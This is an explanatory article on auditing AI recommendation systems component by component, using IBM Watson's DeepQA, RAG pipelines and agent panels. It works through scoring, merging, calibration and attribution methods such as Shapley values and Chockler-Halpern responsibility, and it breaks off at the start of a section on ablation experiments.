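# Auditing AI recommendation systems component by component

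## How systems score and merge candidate answers

Auditing an AI recommendation system component by component means checking each part that contributes to a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. Many AI systems search for material, propose several possible answers, assess each one with separate techniques and combine the assessments into a single result. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, worked this way. Current AI medical assistants often do too. Some look up documents before a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write its own) composes a reply. Others give a patient's case to several language models, which exchange responses and settle on one answer.

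A component is any separately identifiable part of an AI recommendation system whose input and output can be recorded, such as a search step, a rule or a model. Candidate answers are the possible answers or recommendations that the system generates and compares. A scorer is a component that gives a candidate answer a number for one kind of evidence, such as whether the dates fit. The merger is the step that combines scores or opinions into one ranking, confidence or recommendation. The trace is the stored record of every component's inputs and outputs in one run. End-to-end evaluation tests only whether the final output is right, without using the trace. In a component-level audit, the auditor reads the trace, compares each component's output with what it should have been, and works out how much that output affected the final result.

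A recommendation can be unreliable because it is wrong, overconfident or unsupported. A system that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time is overconfident, and it misleads people who rely on the figure even when a given answer is correct. An answer is unsupported if the evidence in the system did not justify it. It may still be correct, perhaps because two errors cancelled or because the right answer happened to be the most famous name on the list. End-to-end evaluation finds wrong answers, and it also finds overconfidence if the evaluators record the confidences. Missing support does not show in the final answer, so an auditor has to examine the steps that produced it.

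### From the clue to the evidence

*Jeopardy!* presents clues as statements, and contestants name the person or thing described. Wrong answers cost money, and players have about three seconds to decide whether to buzz. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes DeepQA, the architecture IBM developed for this game. DeepQA runs more than 100 techniques. Each component outputs features, which are numbers that describe some aspect of the question or of a candidate answer, and the merger chooses an answer only at the end.

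IBM's DeepQA starts by analyzing the question. It parses the sentence and looks for the focus, the part that the answer could replace to make a complete statement, and for the lexical answer type, a word such as "city" that names the kind of thing the answer is. In the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974," the focus is "He," and the only hint of the type is that pronoun. In a sample of 20,000 questions, about 12% named no explicit type, so the system had to infer one from the context. The IBM team reported that judging whether a candidate fits the type was a common source of critical errors.

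The system then generates candidate answers by searching a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and databases (it had no web access during play) and extracting several hundred candidates. For this clue they include Nixon, the correct answer; Ford, who granted the pardon, is an obvious rival. The team tuned the search to catch the right answer even if it also returned many wrong ones, and for about 85% of questions the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates. Good scoring could do little for the other 15% or so, because a scorer can only assess candidates that the search has found. In *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, Murdock and Tesauro measure this step by binary recall, the percentage of questions with the correct answer anywhere on the list. Binary recall evaluates the search components separately from the merger, which makes it one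 of the simplest component-level checks.

Analyzing several hundred candidates thoroughly takes a lot of computing, so DeepQA first filters them with a few scorers that need little computing. Roughly 100 candidates pass. The others go directly to the merger, so a correct answer that fails the filter still reaches the final stage, but with little evidence to support it. For each candidate that passes, DeepQA runs a second search with the candidate as a required term. The search for Nixon returns the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

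More than 50 scorers then run, and three of them evaluate this passage in different ways. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving more credit for rare words. Another uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, a method from molecular biology for comparing sequences, to measure the longest similar stretches of text, such as "on Sept. 8, 1974". Both give Nixon and Ford nearly the same score, because the passage contains both names and matches the clue equally well for either candidate. The third scorer provides almost the only basis in this passage for choosing between them. It compares logical forms, which are graphs that record who did what to whom. Nixon is the object of the pardoning in the passage, and the clue's answer must also be the object of a pardoning, so Nixon scores well and Ford does not.

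Another scorer checks dates. For a clue about someone who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the system's two most likely candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and the date scorer ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Other scorers assess geography, the reliability of a source, and a candidate's popularity. Their developers worked largely independently and had few rules about what a score should mean. Some scorers produce probabilities, while others produce counts or categories. That freedom made scorers easy to add, but it also made their scores difficult to merge.

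### Turning scores into one confidence

Gondek, Lally and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, describe the merger that Watson used on television. They trained it on about 25,000 past *Jeopardy!* questions with known answers. These yielded 5.7 million question-answer pairs, each with 550 features and a label for right or wrong. (The simplified account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* arrives at some 10,000 values per answer; it multiplies the scorers by the pieces of evidence, whereas the merger reduces each feature to one value before it fits a model.)

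The core of the merger is logistic regression, which turns the features x₁ to xₘ of one candidate into a number between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ)))

β₀ is a constant, and each other β is a weight set during training so that right answers in the training data score high and wrong ones score low. A feature with a large positive weight raises the confidence, and one with a negative weight lowers it. If the sum inside the inner brackets is 0, the confidence is 50%. At 2 it is 88%, and at −2 it is 12%. The team used regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the training set. It consistently did better than the other methods they tried, including decision trees and neural networks. DeepQA ranks the candidates by f(x) and reports the same number as its confidence.

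Much of the engineering goes into preparing the features. A candidate may appear in several passages, each with its own score, but the formula needs one value per feature. For scorers that demand close, direct evidence, the merger can keep the best score. For many scorers that accept looser evidence, it uses a decaying sum: the best score, plus half of the next, plus a quarter of the one after that. Scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 would give 1.1. *Multi-dimensional feature merger for Question Answering* (Agarwal, Murdock and colleagues, 2012) later introduced further features for answers whose justification is spread over several passages.

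A score can also mean different things in different questions. If nearly every candidate is of the type that the clue asks for, being of that type proves little; if only one is, it proves a lot. The merger therefore adds a standardised copy of each feature, which it computes within the question:

standardised x = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of that feature over all candidates for the question, and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose a scorer gives 1 for the right type and 0 for the wrong one. If 90 of 100 candidates have the right type, each of those 90 gets a standardised score of 0.33, but if only one does, it gets 9.9.

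A date scorer can't produce a score when the clue contains no date, and a zero would look like evidence against the candidate. The merger therefore adds a flag for each feature to mark a missing score, and gives the flag its own weight. It also uses separate models, each with its own weights, for puzzles, multiple-choice questions, questions that ask for a date or a number, and questions without a usable answer type. For question types with few training examples, the merger passes the general model's score to a specialised model, which learns how much to correct it.

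Different strings may name the same answer. "John F. Kennedy" might have strong evidence for being a president and "Jack Kennedy" for coming from Massachusetts, and neither wins until the system treats them as one person. DeepQA merges equivalent candidates, combines their features and rescores the result. It can mistakenly merge "J.F.K." the person with the airport and present the airport as the answer. To guard against this, an earlier stage ranks the separate strings, and the merged candidate normally takes the higher-ranked name. A later stage passes evidence between candidates that are related but not equivalent. For example, one clue asked for the country that a traveller can reach through Sunan International Airport. Most texts connect the airport with Pyongyang, so the system had to transfer the evidence for Pyongyang to North Korea, the country it is in. An auditor therefore needs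 the trace to see which candidate each piece of evidence behind a final score originally belonged to.

IBM's error analysis shows how one component can distort the whole calculation. In Welty's slides in *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*, the system answers a clue about the Frenchman known as "the father of bacteriology" with a film title, *How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman*, instead of Pasteur. The cause was a search score of 16.2 on a chart where the other values stayed between 0 and 1. A weighted sum doesn't limit the value of any one feature, so an extreme value can outweigh all the others. The engineers capped each value at the highest seen in training. Another clue, about the first foreigner to address a joint session of Congress, in 1824, drew the answer "President Bush". The system lacked a scorer that compared dates, though none of its existing scorers had malfunctioned.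 Once the team added one, Lafayette came out ahead.

Developers could trace such faults because they kept the intermediate results. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) describes an error analysis tool that stored the output of every stage, about 25 megabytes per question, and could compare two versions of the system. In one comparison, the correct answer, "Sam", ranked 32nd in one version and first in the other, and the tool highlighted the feature scores that differed.

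With such a trace and the formula, an auditor can calculate exactly how much each feature within one model contributes to the difference between two candidates' weighted sums, which set their confidences. A single weight is harder to interpret, because most signals enter twice, raw and standardised; the way weight is divided among scorers that measure similar things depends on the training data; and the confidence from one stage becomes a feature in the next. IBM also grouped the features into evidence profiles to summarise them for human readers. For the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country", the profile shows Bolivia ahead on popularity, because of a border dispute that was often in the news, and Argentina, the winner, ahead on geography, passage support and source reliability.

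### Confidence and the choice not to answer

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, four in five are correct. Good confidence estimates also make abstention useful, because the system can decline to answer when its confidence falls below a set threshold.

To measure this, the IBM team often used precision at 70% answered, which is the share of correct answers among the 70% of questions where the system had the highest confidence in its top answer. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the measure with two imaginary systems that can each answer 40% of all questions correctly. The first has perfect confidence estimates, so it gets 80% right when it answers half of the questions and 57% when it answers 70%. The second has confidence scores unrelated to whether its answers are correct, so its precision is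 40% at any threshold. DeepQA reached about 70% precision at 70% answered by the end of 2008 and about 85% by 2010. Winning human players typically answered between 40% and 50% of the questions in a game, with a precision of 85% to 95%.

Precision at 70% answered depends only on the order of the confidences. If a system halved every confidence it reported, the same questions would make up the top 70% and precision would not change. Calibration therefore needs a separate check, particularly given how DeepQA was trained. Wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 94 to 1, and Gondek and colleagues found that the system performed best when each wrong example was given half weight. In logistic regression, that weighting should roughly double the reported odds, so a candidate with a true chance of one in three would come out at about one in two unless a later step corrected the figure. This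 would not harm a quiz player that chooses its threshold by experiment, but it would lead a doctor who reads the figure as a probability to trust the candidate too much.

The right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer loses compared with what a right one gains. In *Jeopardy!*, the two amounts are equal, as Murdock and Tesauro point out, so if nothing else mattered, it would be worth answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. (Watson's actual threshold also depended on the state of the game.) If a wrong answer lost nine times what a right one gained, the break-even point would be 90%. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical Diagnoses* (2011) notes that 80% is enough to bet on in a quiz, but in medicine it leaves a one-in-five chance that the patient has something else. For medical use, IBM therefore had Watson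 list the less likely diagnoses as well, each with its percentage.

### The same parts in newer systems

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages and a language model writes the answer from them. A medical RAG assistant might turn a doctor's question into a search query, rank passages from guidelines and journals by how closely they match it, and give the best few to the language model along with the question. The model then writes a reply, often with citations. In an agent panel, several language-model agents with assigned roles, such as a cardiologist, a radiologist and a moderator, discuss a case and settle on one answer. The agents may all run on the same model with different instructions. Usually each gives an opinion, reads the others' and revises its own over one or more rounds, until a vote or the moderator ends the discussion.

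| Part | DeepQA | RAG pipeline | Agent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question analysis | Parsers that find the focus and answer type | A step that writes the search query, if there is one | Instructions that give each agent the case and a role |
| Candidate answers | Several hundred, all on record | Usually one, in the finished reply | The agents' first opinions |
| Evidence | Passages and database facts for each candidate | Passages for the question as a whole | The case, the models' training and any search results |
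| Scorers | More than 50, with numbers for each candidate | Search and ranking scores for passages | Critiques and votes, mostly in words |
| Merger | Logistic regression with learned weights | The language model that writes the reply | A vote count, or a moderator that writes a summary |
| Confidence | The merger's output, trained on known answers | Often none, or a figure in the text | The share of votes, or a figure in the summary |

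A RAG system closely resembles IBM's system in the search step, where an auditor can check whether it fetched the passage that contains the answer, much as IBM checked whether the right candidate was on the list. The resemblance is weaker in later steps, because RAG scorers rate passages for relevance to the question and no component has to compare one diagnosis with another. The language model may have been close to giving a different answer, but the trace will not show this unless the developers asked for alternatives or ran the model several times.

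The systems differ most in how they merge candidates. A language model has billions of weights, none of which belongs to a particular passage or panel member, so an auditor cannot subtract one candidate's evidence from another's as DeepQA's formula allows. The model may add a fluent explanation, but that explanation is also output and does not necessarily record what determined the answer. Citations have the same weakness, because a cited passage may support a claim that the model took from its training data. To find out what a passage contributed, an auditor generally has to change or remove it and run the system again.

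When a panel of agents decides by majority vote, the merging step is easy to interpret because each agent counts once. The votes themselves are harder to interpret because they may not be independent, in which case five matching votes may carry little more information than one. DeepQA's passage scorers assessed the evidence separately, but agents in a discussion read one another's messages, so their opinions in the second round partly depend on the first. Agents that share an underlying model are also likely to share its errors.

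### When a right answer is not enough

A quiz player earns money for a right answer regardless of how they reached it. If DeepQA had settled the pardon clue by popularity alone, and Nixon had happened to be the more popular name, end-to-end evaluation would have recorded a success. The same method wrongly gives Bolivia as the country with the longest border with Chile. In medicine, a system that recommends a drug because most patients get it may be right for one patient, but it will fail a patient for whom the drug is dangerous.

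A person also has to decide whether to act on a medical recommendation. Murdock and Tesauro expected that a tool for real decision makers would be of little use if it could not convince them of its correct answers. An explanation that convinces without reflecting the evidence is worse, because it removes the doctor's chance to catch an error. IBM was already planning for this kind of use, and later took Watson into cancer care. Slides by Ferrucci (2010) from the same period, also titled *Building Watson*, sketched an evidence profile for a urinary tract infection that showed which kinds of evidence supported the diagnosis and which counted against it. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a later system that breaks a patient's case into individual pieces of information before it proposes a diagnosis or treatment. This gives a doctor more places to disagree with the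 system, but it also adds steps where a mistake can enter.

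## What mathematics can say about each component's share

If a merger adds up weighted scores, an auditor who has the trace and the weights can calculate each component's share of a recommendation without running the system again. The result depends on whether the auditor divides up the winner's lead over its rival, its reported confidence, or the fact that it won.

An example with invented treatments, weights and scores shows the difference. It uses the same logistic formula as DeepQA's merger. A system has to recommend treatment A or B for one patient, using three scorers. Guideline match measures how well a treatment fits published clinical guidelines. Passage similarity measures how closely the text the system found about a treatment resembles the patient's description. Popularity measures how often doctors prescribe a treatment.

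| Scorer | Weight | Score for A | Score for B | Weight × score, A | Weight × score, B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline match | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.80 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| Passage similarity | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.35 | +1.05 |
| Popularity | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| Constant | | | | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |

The logistic formula turns a sum of 0.40 into a confidence of 0.60 and a sum of 0.75 into 0.68, so the system recommends B.

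### Dividing up the lead

The sums in the last row are log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. On this scale each scorer adds its weight times its score, whatever the other scorers do. B's lead over A therefore splits exactly:

lead = Σ βᵢ × (score of B − score of A) = −1.20 + 1.05 + 0.50 = 0.35

The constant cancels because both treatments receive it. Guideline match, probably the scorer a doctor would trust most, counted heavily against B, but the other two scorers together outweighed it.

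The same arithmetic predicts the result of deleting one scorer and leaving the other weights alone. A wins by 0.70 without passage similarity and by 0.15 without popularity, while B wins by 1.55 without guideline match. Popularity contributes less than half as much to B's lead as passage similarity does, but B needs both to win.

A scorer's contribution to confidence, unlike its contribution to log-odds, depends on the order in which the scorers are added. Popularity adds 0.80 to B's log-odds. If it is the first scorer added to the constant, it raises B's confidence from 0.12 to 0.23, a gain of 11 percentage points. If it is added last, it raises B's confidence from 0.49 to 0.68, a gain of 19 points. The score and the weight are the same in both cases, but the gains differ because the logistic curve is steeper near the middle than at the ends.

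A merger with several stages has the same problem. Gondek and colleagues work through the case in which one stage passes its result to the next as a feature. If both stages only added up weighted inputs, a feature's final weight would be its first-stage weight multiplied by the weight that the second stage gives to the first stage's result. But DeepQA applied the logistic formula at every stage because that performed well, so an exact split is possible within a stage but not from the first stage to the last.

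### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with the problem of order by using all the orders. Start with no components, add them one at a time, and note how much the quantity of interest changes when component i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over every possible order. If v(S) is the quantity when only the components in the set S are present, and there are n components, then

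φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(components before i, together with i) − v(components before i)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. The values always add up to the difference between the full system and a system with no components, so nothing remains unassigned.

Each scorer changes B's lead by the same amount regardless of the order in which the scorers are added, so the Shapley values are just those amounts, −1.20, 1.05 and 0.50.

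For the event "B wins", it gives something quite different. Let v be 1 if B is ahead and 0 otherwise. With no scorers the treatments tie, which counts as 0. Three scorers can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Guideline match | Passage similarity | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline, passage, popularity | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guideline, popularity, passage | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Passage, guideline, popularity | −1 | 1 | 1 |
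| Passage, popularity, guideline | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Popularity, guideline, passage | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Popularity, passage, guideline | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the third row, passage similarity puts B ahead, guideline match then puts A ahead, and popularity puts B ahead again. Passage similarity and popularity now have equal shares, although one contributed twice as much to the lead as the other, because neither can outweigh guideline match alone and together they narrowly outweigh it. The lead shows a developer how close the decision was, while the shares are more useful to someone investigating why this patient received B.

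The Shapley values also depend on what the system recommends with no scorers. Suppose B is the standard treatment and the system recommends it whenever the evidence is tied. Then B wins even without scorers, and the Shapley values become −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. They add up to 0 because the scorers as a group didn't change the recommendation.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern take a different approach in *Responsibility and Blame*, starting from the familiar idea that one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. This test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, changing any single vote would not have changed the result, so by this test no vote caused the victory.

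Their solution is to allow some of the other facts to change first. A vote counts as a cause if there is some change to the other votes after which it would be decisive. (The full definition adds conditions that exclude accidental dependence.) The degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that make the outcome depend on the item in question. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election each of the six winning votes is already decisive, and each has responsibility 1.

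In the treatment example, deleting either passage similarity or popularity alone makes A win, so each has responsibility 1 for "B wins". The responsibility of guideline match depends on which alternatives the auditor considers. If a scorer can only be on or off, guideline match has responsibility 0, because switching it off extends B's lead. If a scorer can also return different numbers, guideline match has responsibility 1, because A would have won by 0.05 had it given B 0.1 instead of 0.3.

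Chockler and Halpern discuss a version of the definition that admits only "allowable" settings, to prevent anyone from establishing a cause by imagining an unreasonable situation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a further refinement based on how normal or typical a situation is. For the guideline scorer, the issue is whether a competent scorer could have given B a score of 0.1. Someone who knows the guideline has to judge that, because algebra can't settle it.

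The definition also covers backups, which the simple removal test gets wrong. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, Suzy's throw is still a cause, with responsibility 1 or 1/2 depending on which settings are allowed, and Billy's throw has responsibility 0. A medical system has the same structure if one rule recommends B and a backup rule, which runs only when the first returns nothing, would also have recommended B. Deleting the first rule leaves the output unchanged, even though that rule produced it.

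Responsibilities need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. Chockler and Halpern point out a resulting weakness. The only voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election all have responsibility 1, though the winning voters in the 100–99 election might reasonably feel less responsible. They mention work on a definition based on the Shapley value to separate such cases. If the 99 opposing votes stay fixed, victory requires all 100 supporters, so each supporter's Shapley value is 1/100.

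There is some evidence that the definition matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people assigned responsibility to group members more accurately than a simple would-it-have-happened-anyway test or a model based on how far each player's count was from the true number. This result about what people find natural is useful when an auditor has to explain a finding, but it doesn't establish which component the engineers should repair.

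This framework defines blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility someone could have expected an action to carry, given what they knew beforehand. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The treatment has responsibility 1 for the death. If the doctor didn't know about the danger, the degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor knew. But if the medical literature documents the side effect well, the degree of blame is high relative to what the doctor should have known. For a recommendation system, the calculations in this section measure only responsibility, so they don't determine whether a developer or a doctor should have foreseen the result.

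### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose an engineer adds a second passage scorer to the treatment system without refitting the other weights, and it turns out to be an exact copy of the first, with the same weight of 1.5. The system has no new evidence about the patient or either treatment, but B's log-odds rise from 0.75 to 2.10, its confidence rises from 0.68 to 0.89, and A's confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

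Adding log-odds is correct when the pieces of evidence are independent, both among right answers and among wrong ones. Each piece then multiplies the odds by its own factor, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A copy is not independent of its original, so it should multiply the odds by 1 and add 0 to the log-odds. Refitting would largely correct this overcounting, for example by giving each copy a weight of 0.75.

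The copy distorts the audit as well as the merged scores. B's lead is now 1.40, and deleting any one of the four scorers leaves B in front, so an auditor who tests the components one at a time would conclude that none of them matters much. Chockler and Halpern's measure is more informative here. It now gives each passage scorer and popularity a responsibility of 1/2, because one other scorer has to be removed before any of them becomes decisive. The Shapley values for "B wins" are 5/12 for each of those three and −1/4 for guideline match. Passage evidence now gets 5/6 of the credit, up from 2/3, only because it appears in two components instead of one. An auditor can avoid this by treating the two copies as a single component, but first has to notice that they are copies.

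Exact copies are rare, but partial overlap is common. If n equally accurate scorers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scorers. Five scorers with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Fifty scorers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 3.2, and adding more could never bring the figure above 3.4.

Fitting the weights on past questions corrects for the overlap in those questions. Gondek and colleagues therefore insisted on retraining the models whenever anyone added or changed a component, in more than 7,000 experiments. Overlap was still a problem when they had to choose a small set of features for rare question types. Picking the features that individually correlated best with right answers could give a poor set, because they duplicated one another. At first the team skipped some of the similar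 features by hand. Later they used an automatic method that searched for a good combination and aimed for about one feature per ten training questions.

Retraining cannot correct for overlap that appears afterwards. Two sources may have been independent when the engineers fitted the weights, but one may since have begun to copy the other. A clinical guideline and a hospital protocol that both rest on the same small trial would look like two confirmations. The auditor has to check the sources to find the shared trial, because the scores would be the same if two separate trials had agreed.

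### Gaps, false matches and the wrong weights

A missing score can change which treatment the system recommends. Suppose B is so new that the guideline scorer has no entry for it. If the system records the gap as 0, B's confidence is 0.54 and A wins with 0.60. If the system fills the gap with an average score for other treatments, say 0.6, B's confidence is 0.79 and B wins easily. Neither the 0 nor the 0.6 is evidence about B. DeepQA's merger flagged missing scores and gave the flags their own weights. Gondek and colleagues report that this added 2.4% to accuracy, compared with filling in the average from the training set. But a flag's weight reflects what a gap usually meant in the training questions. If most treatments without a guideline entry were obsolete, the merger would learn to mark down any treatment without one, including a promising new drug.

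Wrongly merging two answers does more damage, because it can create a candidate that is stronger than any real one. Suppose the system mistakes treatments A and B for the same drug and keeps the higher of their two scores from each scorer. The combined candidate has scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 and a confidence of 0.88, well above that of either treatment alone. If the system then gives it the name of the higher-ranked treatment, B, it recommends B with A's guideline support. This happens even though every scorer has worked correctly and every number comes from a real passage or record.

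Whether two names should be merged into one answer can depend on the question. Murdock and Tesauro note that "Lincoln" and "President Lincoln" may be equivalent in a question about the sixteenth American president but not in one about Ford cars. DeepQA also merged answers when one was a more specific version of the other. In a practice game it merged "sword" with "Excalibur" and answered "sword", giving "Excalibur" only after the host asked for something more specific. A medical system that merged "antibiotic" with a particular drug could also produce an answer that is correct but too vague for a prescription.

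An error in classifying the question changes the weights but not the scores. Suppose the treatment system has a separate model for patients with kidney disease, in which guideline match has a weight of 3.0 and everything else is the same. With that model, A would win by 0.25. If the question analysis fails to detect the kidney disease, the system applies the ordinary weights and recommends B. An auditor who checked only the scores would miss the error.

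The harm is greater if the system uses the classification to exclude candidates. In *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing*, Welty, Murdock and colleagues contrast Watson, which treated type as one more piece of evidence, with the popular method of discarding every candidate that is not on a list for the expected type, such as a list of countries or foods. They consider such lists a poor fit for a broad subject area, where even the most frequent types cover only a small fraction of the answers. In the formula, a type scorer with a weight of 1.0 that wrongly returns 0 instead of 1 lowers the right answer's log-odds by 1.0. Strong evidence elsewhere can make up for that loss, but it cannot restore a candidate that a filter has removed.

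### What an evidence profile can reveal

Each dimension in a DeepQA evidence profile, as Ferrucci and colleagues describe it, combines whatever related scores the algorithms produced. In the profile for the clue about Chile's longest land border, popularity favoured Bolivia, while location, passages and sources favoured Argentina. A reader learns much more from this than from the final confidence. If Bolivia had won, the popularity bar would have shown the likely cause. When the merger is a weighted sum, a profile can also be exact if each bar is the sum of its features' contributions to one answer's lead over the other.

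Grouping can hide a conflict, though. In the treatment example, a designer might reasonably combine guideline match and passage similarity as "support in the literature". Their contributions, −1.20 and +1.05, would then appear as a single bar of −0.15, next to a bar of +0.50 for popularity. The reader would see a popular treatment with roughly neutral support in the literature, but not that the guidelines strongly favour A and the retrieved passages favour B almost as strongly. A doctor would want to know this before choosing.

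The larger limit is that a profile shows what moved the score but doesn't show whether the information behind it is true. If an atlas in DeepQA's library had listed the wrong border lengths, the location bar would have been just as long and looked just as authoritative. In the invented example, A's guideline score of 0.9 may come from a guideline that its publishers withdrew last year. The −1.20 would still be the correct contribution of guideline match to B's lead. The auditor has to open the guideline to discover the error.

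### Errors along a chain

So far the scorers have worked side by side. Many systems also have steps that depend on one another: one step interprets the question, another searches, another extracts candidates and another ranks them. If each of four steps is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and the final answer is right only when all four are, then the system is right

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

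or 81% of the time. A developer who tested each part separately might be surprised by that figure.

Assuming that the steps fail independently has a limited effect here. If the four steps always fail on different cases, their errors add up to 20% and the system is right 80% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, it is right 95% of the time. The figure for independent errors is close to the bottom of that range, so dependence between the steps could make the system considerably more accurate but only slightly less accurate.

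The assumption that no later step repairs an error matters. If later steps correct half of the mistakes from each of the first three steps, the error that reaches the end from each of those steps is 2.5%, and the system is right about 88% of the time. DeepQA's designers relied on this effect when they accepted many bad candidates early on, since later scorers could rank them lower.

For one component of DeepQA, we can check the multiplication against a measurement. *Finding needles in the haystack* (Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, 2012) describes Answer Lookup, a component that turned part of a question into a database query. About 11% of questions involved one of the 20 most common relations, such as who acted in which film. The system recognised about 60% of the relations, matched about 80% of names to database entries, and had data for about 80% of the relations it needed. Multiplying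 these four figures gives about 4%. On 3,344 unseen questions, Answer Lookup produced the right answer as a candidate for 3.53%. The estimate came close partly because the steps inside this component could not make up for one another. If the system failed to recognise the relation, for example, it had no query to send.

DeepQA ran document search and passage search side by side. Document search found the right answer for 74.43% of the questions and passage search for 79.40%. If their failures had been independent, at least one of the two would have succeeded on about 95% of the questions. All of DeepQA's search methods together, including Answer Lookup and one more, succeeded on only 87.17%. The methods evidently failed on many of the same questions, so the second search helped much less than its own success rate suggests.

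A system cannot choose a candidate it never generates, however it merges candidates or weights their scores. Ferrucci and colleagues reported that DeepQA's top 250 candidates included the correct answer for about 85% of questions, so even flawless scoring of those candidates could not have answered more than about 85% correctly.

An auditor can use the later figures from Chu-Carroll and colleagues to divide up the system's errors. The system generated the right answer for 87.17% of the questions and ranked it first for 71.32%, so when it generated the right answer, it ranked it first about 82% of the time. It got the other 28.68% of the questions wrong. Better scoring could help only with the 15.85% of all questions for which the right answer was on the list but ranked below another. For the remaining 12.83%, the right answer was never on the list.

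Chu-Carroll and colleagues examined the 429 questions in the first group. In about three-quarters of them, the search had failed, typically because of a detail that wasn't needed to find the answer. One clue, about which animal's neck provides lardo, a cured fat, mentioned the chef Mario Batali, whose name then dominated the search results. In the remaining quarter, the search had returned a relevant passage, but the next step had not extracted the answer from it. These counts show where the errors occurred, but not how much a repair would help. Fixing the search completely would add at most about 320 right answers to the candidate lists. The merger would still have to rank them, and it might do worse than 82% on questions hard enough to make the search fail.

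### What the calculations need

To divide a candidate's lead exactly among the scorers, an auditor needs each scorer's score for every candidate, the weights the merger applied to this question, and a merger that adds the weighted scores. Shapley values and degrees of responsibility do not require an additive merger, but the auditor must define "the system without this component" clearly and have a way to find out what that system would have recommended. Multiplying success rates along a chain requires a rate for each step, measured on cases similar to those the system handles in use, and some knowledge of which errors later steps correct.

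A language model that reads several passages and writes a recommendation generally meets none of the conditions for an exact split. It has no fixed weight for a passage, and the effect of one passage may depend on another. Suppose one passage warns that B is dangerous with a certain heart drug, and another, a note in the patient's record, lists that drug. Either passage alone might leave the recommendation at B, while the two together change it to A. The Shapley value would credit each passage with half of the change. The auditor can't work out such effects in advance from a formula, and so has to run the model with different sets of passages.

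The number of runs this requires grows quickly with the number of passages. Ten passages form 1,024 sets, including the empty one. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the auditor may need 20 runs for each set to estimate how often the model recommends B, which makes 20,480 runs for one patient. Testing a random sample of orders reduces the number of runs but gives an estimate instead of an exact value. Removing a passage also shortens the text and moves the other passages, and either change might affect the answer regardless of what the passage said.

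Agent panels that vote are more like the election. If five agents vote 4–1 for B, none of the four is decisive until another of them switches to A, so each has responsibility 1/2. This assumes that changing one vote leaves the others unchanged. If the first agent to speak persuaded two of the others, a different opinion from that agent might have turned the result into 4–1 for A, and its responsibility would be 1. The vote count is the same in both cases, and only a record of the discussion and a rerun from that agent's first message could distinguish them.

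Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, extend Chockler and Halpern's measure to groups of AI agents and state the conditions under which it gives exact results. The auditor must be able to rerun every component identically, with fixed model weights and the same random choices. All influence between agents must pass through the recorded channel, because an audit of the record cannot detect an instruction sent another way. Even processing several requests at once can change the rounding of numbers enough to prevent an identical rerun. Auditors usually cannot rerun models on a provider's servers identically, so for these models Du and Chen replace the exact check with repeated runs and a confidence interval.

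Developers can make more of the mathematics apply by restricting what the language model does. If the model scores each treatment separately on guideline match and the other criteria, and a fixed formula combines the scores, the auditor can again split the lead exactly into each component's share and compute how changing any score would have affected the result. The auditor still would not know how the model arrived at a guideline score of 0.3 for B, but could compare that score with the guideline.

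## Experiments that remove, replace or disturb a component

An auditor who can't calculate a component's effect from a formula can change the component and run the system again. Ablation removes the component. Oracle substitution replaces its output with the correct output. Perturbation alters the system's input slightly to show which components respond when they shouldn't. Each method measures something different, and what ablation measures depends on whether the auditor refits the merger afterwards.

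| Design | What the auditor does | What the result measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation without refitting | Removes a component and keeps the merger's weights | How much the present system relies on the component | A way to run the system without it |
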